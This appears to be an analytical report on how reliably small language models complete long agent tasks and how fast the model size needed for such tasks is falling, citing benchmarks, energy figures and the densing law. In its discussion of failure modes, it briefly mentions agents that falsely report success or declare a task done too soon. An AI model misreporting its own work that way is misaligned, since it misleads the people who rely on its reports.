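A smaller model can use much less energy than a larger one on short tasks and much more on long ones. In the order task, Llama 3.2 3B used 0.39 kilojoules (kJ) per completed 20-step task, about a tenth of what Qwen3.8 27B used. At 100 steps, Qwen3 1.7B used 39 kJ, almost four times as much as Qwen3 8B. The 27B model was never the most efficient for orders within 150 steps. In the harder tools task, the most efficient size rose from 1B for the shortest tasks to 1.7B, 3B and 8B, and then to 27B beyond about 50 to 60 steps. The measurements cover only the graphics card, not the rest of the computer, and don't show what a provider would charge.

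### Reliability changes during a task

The formula p^L assumes that the hundredth step is as easy to get right as the first. Siraj and Barbati found this only roughly true. For several mid-sized models, errors in the order task came later than they would with a constant error rate, and the success rate differed from the formula's prediction by as much as 30 to 45 percentage points.

Their energy figures suggest a similar pattern for the best model on the tools task. Qwen3.8 27B used 12.2 kJ per completed 50-step task and roughly 9 to 10 kJ per attempt, so about three-quarters of its attempts must have succeeded. A constant 98.8% success rate per step would give 54%. If errors become more common later in a run, measuring only the first ten steps will overestimate how long a task the agent can do.

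*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four kinds of artificial task and analysed 10,664 runs. It compared whether success falls with task length geometrically (as p^L, where p is single-step accuracy and L is the number of steps), in a straight line, or suddenly after a threshold. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. However, single-step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, whereas p^L treats it as constant.

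That fall may come from early errors spreading rather than from later steps being harder. Agents in the study rarely recovered from a first error, and in a task such as tracking account balances, one wrong balance makes later answers wrong too. The remedy depends on the cause. If later steps are harder, the agent needs a better model or shorter tasks, but if an early error is spreading, catching it in time may be enough.

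Some success rates fall more sharply with task length than a constant success rate per step would predict. In the one task where agents chose their own tool calls, they had to follow a hidden chain of links. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8, and only 13% at 16. A constant rate based on the 8-step result would give 76% at 16. But the data are noisy, with Qwen2.5-7B rising from 7% at 4 steps to 33% at 16. Every score is a multiple of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 runs each. The models, which include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, are also old, so their success rates are a poor guide to current small models.

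One of Mittal's projections does not follow from the figures given for it. The paper uses a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success at 8 steps and 24% at 100, but 0.61^8 is about 0.02 and 0.61^100 is practically zero. The projection may be an average of separate results for each model and task, though the paper does not state this. Such an average can be far higher, and would mainly reflect the easiest tasks. For example, if per-step reliability is 99.9% on one task and 20% on another, the mean is about 60%. At 8 steps, the first task succeeds 99% of the time and the second almost never, so average success is about 50%.

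The same problem affects any benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, grouped by how long a person would need, from under five minutes to over two hours. It concludes that success falls faster as tasks get longer than a constant error rate would predict. Its main example is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks. The paper assumes that long tasks have four times as many steps, so a constant error rate would mean passing 33% of them, but the model passed 22%.

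However, the same calculation gives the opposite result for eight of the ten models. It predicts that Mistral Small 3.2, a 24B model, would pass about 30% of long tasks, but the model passed 63%. The fourfold assumption is also doubtful. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Their results show that most models do worse on longer tasks, but not that errors become more frequent with each step.

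Short tests can hide large differences between models. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B passed about 76% and 75% of short tasks, but 34% and 55% of the longest. Larger models did not always do better. On software tasks that take a person at least half an hour, the smaller Mistral Small 3.2 passed 70% and Llama 3.3 70B only 12%. Mistral's result supports Karmakar and Chatterjee's suspicion that it scored low on AgentFloor's two-tool chains because of a mismatch in tool-call format.

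*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tests whether models can keep repeating an easy operation when no planning or tool use is needed. The models worked through long lists, adding numbers, sorting identifiers, looking up words or rearranging tables. As the combined length of input and output grew from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, the share of correct records fell by 62.8% on average across seven open-weight models. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% to 55%.

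At the greatest length, Qwen3.5 35B-A3B was only 3 percentage points behind the 122B-A10B model in the share of correct records. But a company reconciling invoices needs the whole list to be right. The 35B model produced 2 fully correct documents out of 240, the 122B model 11, and DeepSeek 41. DeepSeek's errors were concentrated in certain tasks. It got 96% of the arithmetic records right but only 26% of the table records. It averaged 55% correct, and each document had hundreds or thousands of records, so evenly spread errors would have left it with practically no perfect documents.

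The models often seemed to apply the right operation but lose track of the records, for example by producing correctly sorted lists of the wrong identifiers. Removing the record numbers from the input lowered sorting accuracy by 64%, so numbering the items is an easy improvement for any harness. Willette and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning, so the models might do better in normal use.

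### What a lack of persistence looks like

Persistence means continuing with useful work until the task is done or there is a good reason to stop. An agent that lacks it may stop early, repeat the same action, call tools that do not exist, or declare success too soon. All of these count as a wrong step in the formula p^L, but they need different remedies.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on how agents fail. In one study of web agents, success rates of 40 to 50% fell below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history. The agents still had the information they needed in their input, but they lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. In another study, coding agents in long conversations reread the same files and repeated commands that had already failed.

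GPT-5 and Gemma 4 26B failed differently on AgentFloor's hardest tier, which involves long plans and lasting constraints. Karmakar and Chatterjee sorted both models' runs by outcome.

| Outcome on the hardest tier | GPT-5 | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 10% | 0% |
| Stopped after at least two successful tool calls | 39% | 23% |
| Stopped after one tool call or none | 24% | 0% |
| Completed only part of the task | 18% | 0% |
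| Ran out of steps | 8% | 41% |
| Called a tool that does not exist | 0% | 36% |

GPT-5 gave up in 63% of its runs, usually before reaching its step limit, so doubling the limit helped on only one task. Gemma kept going but ran out of steps or invented tools. Karmakar and Chatterjee expect that a higher limit would mostly lead Gemma to invent more tools. They suggest clearer tool templates or an earlier instruction to submit an answer, but have tested neither.

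Each failed run in the table gets only one label, and inventing a tool takes priority, so some runs with that label may also have run out of steps. Karmakar and Chatterjee also caution that early stopping may come from the prompt's wording rather than a limit on the model's ability. If so, a developer could fix some of it without a larger model.

These failures are hard to detect automatically. Khanal and colleagues measured how varied an agent's recent tool calls were and treated high variety as a sign of "meltdown", meaning that the agent had stopped working coherently. By this measure, DeepSeek V3 melted down in 19% of its longest tasks, while most smaller models never did. They suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies. But the measure misses the simplest kind of loop, in which an agent repeats one call, because those calls have very little variety. To catch such loops,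 their harness ended a run if the agent made the same call three times within six steps.

False reports of success are easier to catch because someone can check the result directly, as Wang and Huang did by checking the files their agents were meant to leave.

### Retries, checkers and help from a larger model

Developers can train models to persist, but someone with a fixed model has to rely on the software around it. The simplest remedy is to try again. If an agent may make up to K attempts at a task, the probability that at least one succeeds is

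1 − (1 − p^L)^K.

If a model gets three attempts at a task, each attempt needs only a 41.5% chance of success to give an 80% chance that at least one succeeds. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time could then handle tasks of 17 steps, up from 4 with a single attempt. Siraj and Barbati show that retries don't change the average cost per success, because they raise the total cost and the number of successes in the same proportion.

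This assumes that attempts are independent, which is often false. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4o completed 61% of retail service tasks on a single attempt, but only 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61% chance of success, the second figure would be about 2%. The model must therefore pass some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time, and retries help little with the tasks it usually fails. At a temperature of zero, resending the same prompt may reproduce the error, so the harness should add something new, such as the error message.

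Retries also need a checker, a program or person that can tell failed attempts from successful ones. Checking each step is much more efficient than checking only at the end. With a perfect checker and one retry per step, a model that is 95% reliable on each step becomes 99.75% reliable and has an 80% chance of completing 89 steps, with only about 5% more calls to the model. If the checker catches only four in five errors, the number of steps it can complete with the same chance of success falls to 18. Improving the checker can therefore help as much as switching to a larger model.

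Albayaydh and colleagues describe mixed evidence on whether checks help. On a travel-planning benchmark, reasoning models alone satisfied all the constraints about 10% of the time, while the best reported set-up with external verifiers and critics reached about 65%. But a study of ten agents found that producing several attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. Wang and Huang found that checks before an agent could declare its work finished made no clear difference. A check is most useful when it compares the result with something outside the model, such as the booking database, and when the agent can act on the failure the check finds.

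Khanal and colleagues recommend splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this could raise Qwen3 30B's success on the longest tasks by 41.5 points. That estimate assumes the whole task would succeed as often as one short part, but every part has to succeed. If a task splits into four parts and the model passes each 75.8% of the time, it completes the whole task 33% of the time, about the same as its 34% without splitting. Splitting helps mainly by allowing a check after each part. If those checks were perfect and the model could retry each failed part once, it would complete the whole task 79% of the time.

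Two common ways of managing a long history did not help in these studies. Mittal found that success fell faster with length when the agent received a shortened history. Khanal and colleagues gave agents a scratchpad for notes. It improved long-task results for none of the ten models and worsened them for six. Better designs may work, but a developer should first test a small model without either method.

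Handing some steps to a larger model works well when most of the difficulty is in a few steps. Suppose a 20-step task has 18 routine steps that a small model gets right 99.5% of the time and two hard steps that it gets right 70% of the time. The small model completes the whole task 45% of the time. If a larger model takes over the two hard steps and gets each right 97% of the time, the success rate rises to 86%. In the home-automation study by Kasnesis and colleagues, a system that used a large hosted model only for planning and coding did as well as one that used it throughout. Siraj and Barbati propose switching models partway through a task, based on the crossover length of the remaining work, but have not tested this.

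The approach is much less useful when all steps are about equally hard. If a small model gets each of 20 steps right 95% of the time, perfect help with two of them raises its chance of completing the task only from 36% to 40%. The developer also has to know in advance which steps are hard, or have a checker that detects when the small model has failed. And an agent that needs a hosted model for even two steps does not run entirely on its owner's computer, so the provider can still see and refuse those calls.

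Irreversible actions limit all of these methods, because an agent cannot retry a payment that has already gone through. Siraj and Barbati calculate the longest task each model could complete in one attempt with a 90% success rate. In the order task, the limit is about 9 steps for Llama 3.2 3B, 52 for Qwen3 8B and 230 for Qwen3.8 27B. Between about 112 and 230 steps, only the 27B model is reliable enough, even though smaller models use less energy when failed attempts can be retried. In the tools task, no model meets the 90% requirement beyond about 9 steps.

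In such cases, an alternative to using a larger model is to change the task. Siraj and Barbati suggest, for example, having a person confirm each irreversible action. The airline agent changes nothing until its final request, however often it looks up the booking or reads the fare rules. A check just before that request can still catch an earlier mistake, so a small model may be enough. If almost every step issues a refund or changes an order, the agent needs a check before each one, and a person who has to approve them all may save little time by using an agent.

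## Measuring how fast the required model size falls

Testing the same task at two dates shows how fast the minimum capable model is shrinking. If it has N₁ parameters at the first date and N₂ parameters t months later, the halving time is

t ÷ log₂(N₁/N₂).

For example, if the smallest model able to do a task shrinks from 27B to 9B parameters in a year, the halving time is 7.6 months. Calculating this requires testing old and new models on the same agent task with the same harness, which is rarely done. Most published estimates are based on question-answering benchmarks or training compute, and neither converts directly into a rate for agents.

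### The densing law

The best-known estimate is the densing law, proposed by Sun Maosong's team at Tsinghua University. It describes how fast capability density has grown.

To calculate density, the team first trains reference models of several sizes in the same way. It fits one curve for how their prediction error falls as parameters and training text increase, and another for how benchmark scores rise as the error falls. The team then combines the two curves to predict the score of a reference model of any size.

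The team then uses the curves to find the size at which a reference model would match another model's benchmark scores. This is the other model's effective size, and dividing it by the model's actual size gives the density. A 4B model that does as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3.

Finally, the team takes the highest density that any model had reached by each date and fits a straight line to its logarithm:

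ln(ρ_max) = At + B.

Here ρ_max is the record density, t is the number of days since Meta released Llama 1 in February 2023, A is the growth rate and B sets the starting level. Density doubles every ln 2 ÷ A days, so the model size needed to reach the same scores halves over the same period.

The first version of the analysis found A ≈ 0.0073 a day, which means a doubling every 95 days. The journal version, which covers 51 open-weight models released between February 2023 and April 2025, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law", revealing inherent trends in efficient development*. That is about 3.4 doublings a year, and 2^3.4 ≈ 11, so the size needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year. At that rate, a 2.5B model would match today's 27B model a year from now. The earlier figure would give a 14-fold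 fall, so even a small change in the doubling time matters in projections over several years.

The rate has also increased over time. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the team found a halving time of 4.7 months before ChatGPT's release and 3.1 months after.

Density rose from below 0.1 for Llama 1 to about 3 for Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B. The team attributes this largely to more and better training data, and notes that Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Of the pruned or distilled models the team checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it came from. The team suspects that developers trained the others too little after shrinking them.

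The team measured only base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions or use tools, so differences in later training do not affect the comparison. But that training is a large part of what makes a model useful as an agent, and the law leaves out any reduction in size that comes from better training in tool use.

### Evidence from newer models

A good test of the law would repeat the density calculation on models released after April 2025, when the journal version's sample ended. The closest available check is Li's (2026) *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a preprint from the company Pine AI that includes open-weight models released up to June 2026. Li finds that newer models of a given size do better on reasoning benchmarks, but barely better on questions about obscure facts.

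Li's own test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, such as the year a little-known museum opened or the research field of a computer scientist with few citations. A model cannot work out these answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. Li modelled the scores of 100 open-weight models, released from September 2023 onwards, as a function of size and release date. A model with ten times the parameters scored about 15 percentage points higher. If the required size had halved every 3.5 months, models of a fixed size should have gained 1.29 points a month. They gained 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even at the top of that interval, the required size would halve only about every 14 months.

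Li overstates this result by calling it a falsification of the densing law. The law is a fit to the densest model at each date, whereas Li fits the average model, and the highest density can rise faster than the average. Li also counts refusals as wrong answers and reports that newer models in several families refuse more often, which could hide some gains. But the difference between 0.13 and 1.29 points a month is large, and the result makes sense because a given number of parameters can hold only so many facts.

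Li also compared developers' published scores on four other benchmarks. At a fixed size, newer models did clearly better on three of them, but not on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall.

| Benchmark | What it mostly tests | Models | Gain per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | 30 | 0.58 points |
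| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science problems | 30 | 1.99 points |

Converting these gains into halving times also requires knowing how much the score rises with model size. The GPQA Diamond figure would match the densing law's 3.5 months if a model ten times as large scored about 23 points higher. If size had the same effect on MMLU-Pro, the halving time there would be 8.4 months. So the improvement continued in a sample that runs to mid-2026, but the data don't confirm a halving time of 3.5 months. Li also pooled all the years, so the average could hide a slowdown after April 2025.

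The limit on stored facts matters less for agents than for a chatbot that answers from memory. The airline agent can look up a fare rule, as long as the model recognises that it needs to. An agent that has no search tool, or that has to know which technical options exist, will gain less from newer small models than the reasoning benchmarks suggest.

### Estimates based on training compute

Several researchers have measured how fast the training compute needed for a given score falls. Their results are often quoted alongside the densing law, which measures something different. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) combines estimates of training compute from the research group Epoch AI with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score thresholds, Scher found the models that reached it with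 less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. Its slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

The required compute fell 8.6-fold a year at a threshold of 20 points, 210-fold at 25 points, and almost 30,000-fold at 45 points. The median slope was 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the slopes on a logarithmic scale, using weights chosen by judgement, and got 57-fold, rounded to 60 in the title. Taking other research into account, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

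The median is safer than the weighted figure, which depends heavily on the 45-point threshold. Without that threshold, Scher's other slopes and weights give a weighted figure of about 25-fold. The line for 45 points covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the threshold with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. As Scher points out, training did not become ten times more efficient in that week.

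Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that took different tests on a single scale of capability. Their main method assumes that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated the effect of compute from families of similar models and treated the remaining improvement over time as algorithmic progress. Scher notes that their estimate of the effect of compute rests on just 12 Llama models. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also drew lines through record models, much as Scher did. They found yearly falls from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and called the method quite unreliable.

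Other estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three in which the training compute needed halves every 6 to 8 months, a fall of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and finds uncertainty ranges that together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

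### Why a fall in compute is not a fall in size

By the rule of thumb given earlier, training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If developers keep D in proportion to N, compute grows with the square of model size. A 16-fold fall in compute then means a fourfold fall in size, so size takes twice as long to halve as compute does.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Yearly fall in size if data stays in proportion | Halving time for size |
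|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, appendix median | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 7.2 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 4.0-fold | 6.0 months |
| Scher, overall expectation | 20-fold | 4.5-fold | 5.6 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 57-fold | 7.5-fold | 4.1 months |

All of these are slower than the densing law's elevenfold fall in model size a year. If training data shrinks in proportion to model size, that rate would require training compute to fall about 116-fold a year.

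The gap is smaller if developers also train small models for longer. Suppose that for models of equal ability, compute falls by a factor g and the number of training tokens per parameter rises by a factor h. The size then falls by

√(g × h).

If g is 16, Scher's median, and tokens per parameter rise about sevenfold in the same year, size falls elevenfold. Size can fall even when g is 1, meaning that compute doesn't fall. By the same rule of thumb, training a 65B model on Llama 1's 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.5 × 10²³ operations. Training an 8B model, about an eighth of the size, on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens takes more operations, 7.2 × 10²³.

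Training compute can also fall much faster than size. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the original's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold fall in compute but only a 1.7-fold fall in size. The compute figure excludes the compute used to train the original model.

Scher's own check on the trend shows the same difference. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the index with about an eleventh of the training compute. That gives a halving time for compute of 2.2 months. But the newer model has 30B parameters to hold in memory, compared with 72B for the older one, so the halving time for size is 5.9 months. The 5.9-month figure is an upper limit, because a smaller new model might have matched the old one.

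The newer model also generated about seven times as many tokens to complete the index. Scher estimates that this cost about $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. Over the same seven and a half months, training compute fell elevenfold and size fell 2.4-fold, while the price of completing the index rose elevenfold. Price trends therefore depend heavily on whether they account for the number of tokens used. Scher found that the price per token for a given score fell 37-fold a year at the median, but cites work by Gundlach and others that found only a 5- to 10-fold fall after accounting for token use.

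Savings in compute may also be smaller for small training runs. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains to innovations that help more as training compute grows. In an example Epoch AI gives from that research, switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds for modern models, a rate measured on the largest training runs would overstate the savings for a developer with a small budget.

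### Shah's objections to the 60-fold estimate

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, criticised Scher's estimate in the comments. He argued that the result came largely from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely believed to have made up for inefficient training with enormous amounts of compute, so the next models to reach the same scores looked very efficient by comparison. Shah suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with inefficient models and with efficient ones.

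Scher reran the analysis without these two models. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, though he still thought the change was big given that it was probably due to Grok 3 alone.

He also objected that a method producing such different slopes could not be reliable. In one version of the analysis, the slopes ranged from 1.15-fold to over 19,000-fold a year, and including Grok 4 pushed some into the billions or higher. Scher replied that the spread was a reason to doubt any particular number, but that most of the slopes were well above the threefold rate Scher had previously believed. That reply reasonably supports a fast rate, but not the specific figure of 60.

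Shah also questions what the scores measure, because developers may train later models more heavily for the benchmarks and test questions may leak into training data over time. Later models are also more likely to reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Scher considers longer reasoning a genuine algorithmic improvement and thinks the cost of running models is usually too small to matter for catastrophic risk. Shah's point about longer reasoning is more relevant to someone who wants to run an agent on a laptop, since a model that needs seven times as many tokens may be too slow.

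By the end of the exchange, Scher's and Shah's forecasts were close. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 and used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. Scher expected some model to reach 65 with 1.9 × 10²³ operations by 29 September 2026, a 20-fold fall. Shah expected 3 × 10²³ by the same date, about a 13-fold fall, although he thought the measure would overstate real progress. If training data shrinks in proportion to model size, these forecasts imply 4.5-fold and 3.6-fold falls in size. The forecasts are best checked against the 2025 version of the index, because a change in its benchmarks would change what a score of 65 means.

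### Two generations of models on AgentFloor

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models on AgentFloor, the benchmark of six increasingly hard tiers described earlier. They used the same harness for five Qwen3 models between 0.6B and 32B and one newer model, Qwen3.5 2B. We can use these results to estimate a halving time directly from agent tasks, with the Qwen3 models as the reference models, as in the densing law.

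AgentFloor does not list release dates, but Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 2B are at most about a year apart, because Alibaba released Qwen3 in late April 2025 and the AgentFloor paper, dated 4 May 2026, includes Qwen3.5 2B. The table uses this upper limit of twelve months. If the gap was shorter, the halving times would be too, and a ten-month gap would make them all a sixth shorter.

| Tier | Qwen3.5 2B | Smallest Qwen3 model that does at least as well | Fall in size | Halving time |
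|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 44% | 0.6B (80%) | none | none |
| One tool call | 68% | 1.7B (69%) | none | none |
| Two tool calls | 80% | 14B (84%) | 7-fold | 4.3 months |
| Choosing the next step | 40% | none (32B scored 36%) | 16-fold or more | 3 months or less |
| Combining sources | 32% | none (best score 9%) | unclear | unclear |
| Long plans | 0% | 0.6B (0%) | unclear | unclear |
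| All tiers | 44% | 14B (48%) | 7-fold | 4.3 months |

Results from the tier where the agent must choose its next step, taken alone, suggest that the required model size was falling faster than the densing law predicts. But between the same two generations, the minimum size did not fall for single tool calls or for following instructions. On following instructions, the new 2B model did far worse than the old 1.7B model, which scored 76%.

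The average over all tiers hides these differences and is sensitive to the gaps between model sizes. Qwen3.5 2B scored 44.0% overall, between the 8B model's 40.7% and the 14B model's 48.0%. Interpolating between those scores gives it an effective size of about 10B, which means the required size fell fivefold, halving about every five months.

For some tiers, a halving time for model size cannot capture the difference between Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. On combining sources, the 0.6B Qwen3 model scored 8% and the 32B one, about fifty times as large, scored 9%, so there is no reason to think a still larger Qwen3 model would have reached the 32% of Qwen3.5 2B. Something other than size must have made the difference, most likely training. Size also made little difference to following instructions, where all five Qwen3 models scored between 76% and 88%.

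No Qwen3 model scored above 4% on long plans in AgentFloor. When both generations fail almost every time, a test cannot show whether small models are catching up, so AgentFloor gives no halving time for the long tasks that matter most for capable agents.

The 16-fold figure is also uncertain. As explained earlier, repeated runs of the same prompt often gave the same result, so each score may reflect only about 25 distinct trials. In that case, 36% and 40% differ by a single trial. The 95% interval for Qwen3.5 2B is 31% to 49%. If its true rate were 31%, the model would fall between the 8B and 32B Qwen3 models, and interpolating again would give a fall of about ninefold and a halving time of 3.8 months.

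Neither model would be useful at that level, because both fail about three times in five. No model in AgentFloor reaches a 60% pass mark on this tier. Two-tool chains give a more meaningful result. With a pass mark of 60% or 70%, again using the lower end of the interval, the smallest Qwen model that passes fell from 14B to 2B. At 80%, no Qwen model of either generation passes.

Even this sevenfold fall depends on whether the Qwen3 models use step-by-step reasoning. Switching it off made the 14B model worse at two-tool chains and the 32B model better. Without reasoning, the 32B model would be the smallest Qwen3 model to match the new model's 80%, so the fall would be 16-fold. A fair comparison would use each model's best setting in both generations, which here still gives a sevenfold fall.

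Comparing models within one family makes it less likely that differences in tool-call format distort the comparison, but it may exaggerate how fast the overall minimum fell. If another developer already had a 7B model that could handle two-tool chains in April 2025, the minimum fell only 3.5-fold, from 7B to 2B, and the halving time was closer to seven months. Running AgentFloor on the other small models of that date would check this, and it would be fairly easy because Karmakar and Chatterjee have released the tasks and the harness.

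### Biases in halving times

Training towards benchmarks makes the required model size appear to fall faster than it does. If developers train new models on questions like those in a test, a small model can match an older, larger one on that test and still do worse at ordinary work. Epoch AI's author thinks this justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

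Tests of tool use have a related problem. Scher observes that hardly anyone trained models for tool use two years earlier, so an index with many agent tasks puts old models at a disadvantage. When developers start training for a skill they previously ignored, the size needed for it can drop sharply. That drop is real and useful, but it happens only once, so a halving time measured over a period that includes it will be too short for the years that follow.

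Leaked test questions have a similar effect, because newer models have had more chance to see them. The Tsinghua team left out instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, but noted that some developers also mix similar material into the first stage of training. AgentFloor's made-up tasks were better protected, but that protection weakens now that they are public.

Models of different sizes score about the same on tests that are too easy. On AgentFloor's single tool calls, the 4B and 26B Gemma 4 models and the 32B Qwen3 model all scored 96%. A new model with the same score could have an effective size anywhere from 4B to 32B, a range of three halvings. An estimate of its effective size could be too high or too low, but an analyst looking for record densities is more likely to notice the errors that make a small model look better than it is.

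Searching for record models adds another bias, because the model that sets a record is often one whose score or size estimate is wrong in its favour. Incorrect compute estimates for a few models led an early version of Scher's analysis to put the yearly fall in compute at about 200-fold. Single models still have a large effect in the corrected data. The line for a threshold of 25 points starts with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and includes LG's EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, released a year later. If both scores are accurate, the required size fell 340-fold in a year, but Shah could not explain the small model's score. Leaving out the most influential model on that line reduces the estimated yearly fall in compute from 210-fold to 50-fold.

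This bias grows as developers release more models. Suppose measured densities are typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and 5 equally good models come out at the start of a two-year period and 50 at the end. On average, the luckiest of the 5 will appear about 2.2 times as dense as it is, and the luckiest of the 50 about 4.8 times. That difference alone would make a true sevenfold yearly fall look like the densing law's elevenfold fall. As with lucky passes on a single test, the remedy is to rerun each record-setting model on fresh tasks.

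A different kind of selection affects estimates that rely on training compute. An Epoch AI author once assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly untrue. The estimated saving is too low if developers with better methods also use more compute, and too high if they use less. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make true growth as much as nine times slower than the author estimated.

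Knowledge tests are also a poor substitute for agent tasks, though it is hard to know which way they mislead. They may understate how fast the required size falls, because remembering facts takes parameters that an agent with a search tool may not need. They can also overstate it, because a model that answers one question well may still lose track of a task after ten steps. For example, Qwen3.5 2B chose its next step and combined sources better than any Qwen3 model, but failed every attempt at a long plan.

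## Measuring how far small models trail the best models on agent tasks

Someone who wants to know when a model running on a laptop will match today's best model can measure the lag instead of the halving time. The lag is the time between the best model of any size reaching a score and a small model reaching it. Calculating it requires only dated scores from the same test for both groups of models, with no reference models or assumption about how scores depend on size. Such scores are plentiful for exam questions but much scarcer for agent tasks.

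### How to read a lag

The analyst first chooses a hardware limit, such as one graphics card, and works out the largest model that fits on it. On a chart of scores against release dates, one line follows the best score of any model so far and another follows the best score of any model within the limit. The lag at a score s is the horizontal distance between the lines:

lag(s) = date a small model first scored at least s − date any model first scored at least s.

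According to a table Epoch AI published in 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in December 2024. The first model under 40B parameters to reach 52 was a 30B Qwen3 model, which scored 53 in late July 2025, 7.8 months later. The lag at 53 was only 5.9 months, because no model of any size had scored that high until OpenAI's o3-mini at the end of January 2025.

Lags on a single measure can vary much more than this, depending on which small model is chosen. On LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, GPT-4 Preview had a rating of 1,314 in November 2023. No small model matched it until Alibaba's QwQ-32B in March 2025, a lag of 16 months. Six days after QwQ-32B, Google released Gemma 3 27B, with a rating of 1,363. The best models had first passed that level in October 2024, so Gemma's lag was less than five months.

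The vertical distance between the lines is the gap in scores at a given time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the large open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a later version of the index. That matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Nobody can calculate the lag at 60 until an open-weight model reaches that score. Averaging the lag only over scores that small models have already matched therefore leaves out the scores that take longest to match, and can make the lag look too short.

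### Epoch AI's estimate for one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. It set the size limit at 28B parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40B for the later RTX 5090, with each parameter compressed to 4 bits. It fitted a straight line to each group's record scores to smooth out the jumps between releases, then averaged the distance between the lines.

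| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (user votes) | 12.4 months |

The first three figures partly overlap, because the index included both of the other tests. The longest lag comes from the only measure based on user preferences. Epoch AI also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

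Raising the limit from 28B to 40B parameters could shorten the lag by admitting larger models, even if small models haven't improved. The effect is modest in Epoch AI's table, where the lag at an index score of 49 falls from 8.0 months to 7.3. Using a machine with much more memory makes more difference. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) follows the best open-weight model that runs on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. By May 2026, this was a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284B parameters. The lag for models that run on a laptop is therefore hard to interpret unless the analyst specifies the laptop.

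Extending the trend lines into the future is also risky. On LM Arena, small models gained 125 points a year and the best models gained 80. At those rates, small models would close a 12.4-month lag in about two years and then overtake the best models of any size. That is impossible, because a small model that took the lead would itself be the best model of any size.

The main weakness of the estimate for agents is that none of the four measures tests long tasks with tools. Epoch AI also assumed that the model handles only about 8,000 tokens at a time. An agent with a long history needs more memory, so 40B is a generous limit for such an agent.

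### A newer figure for small models

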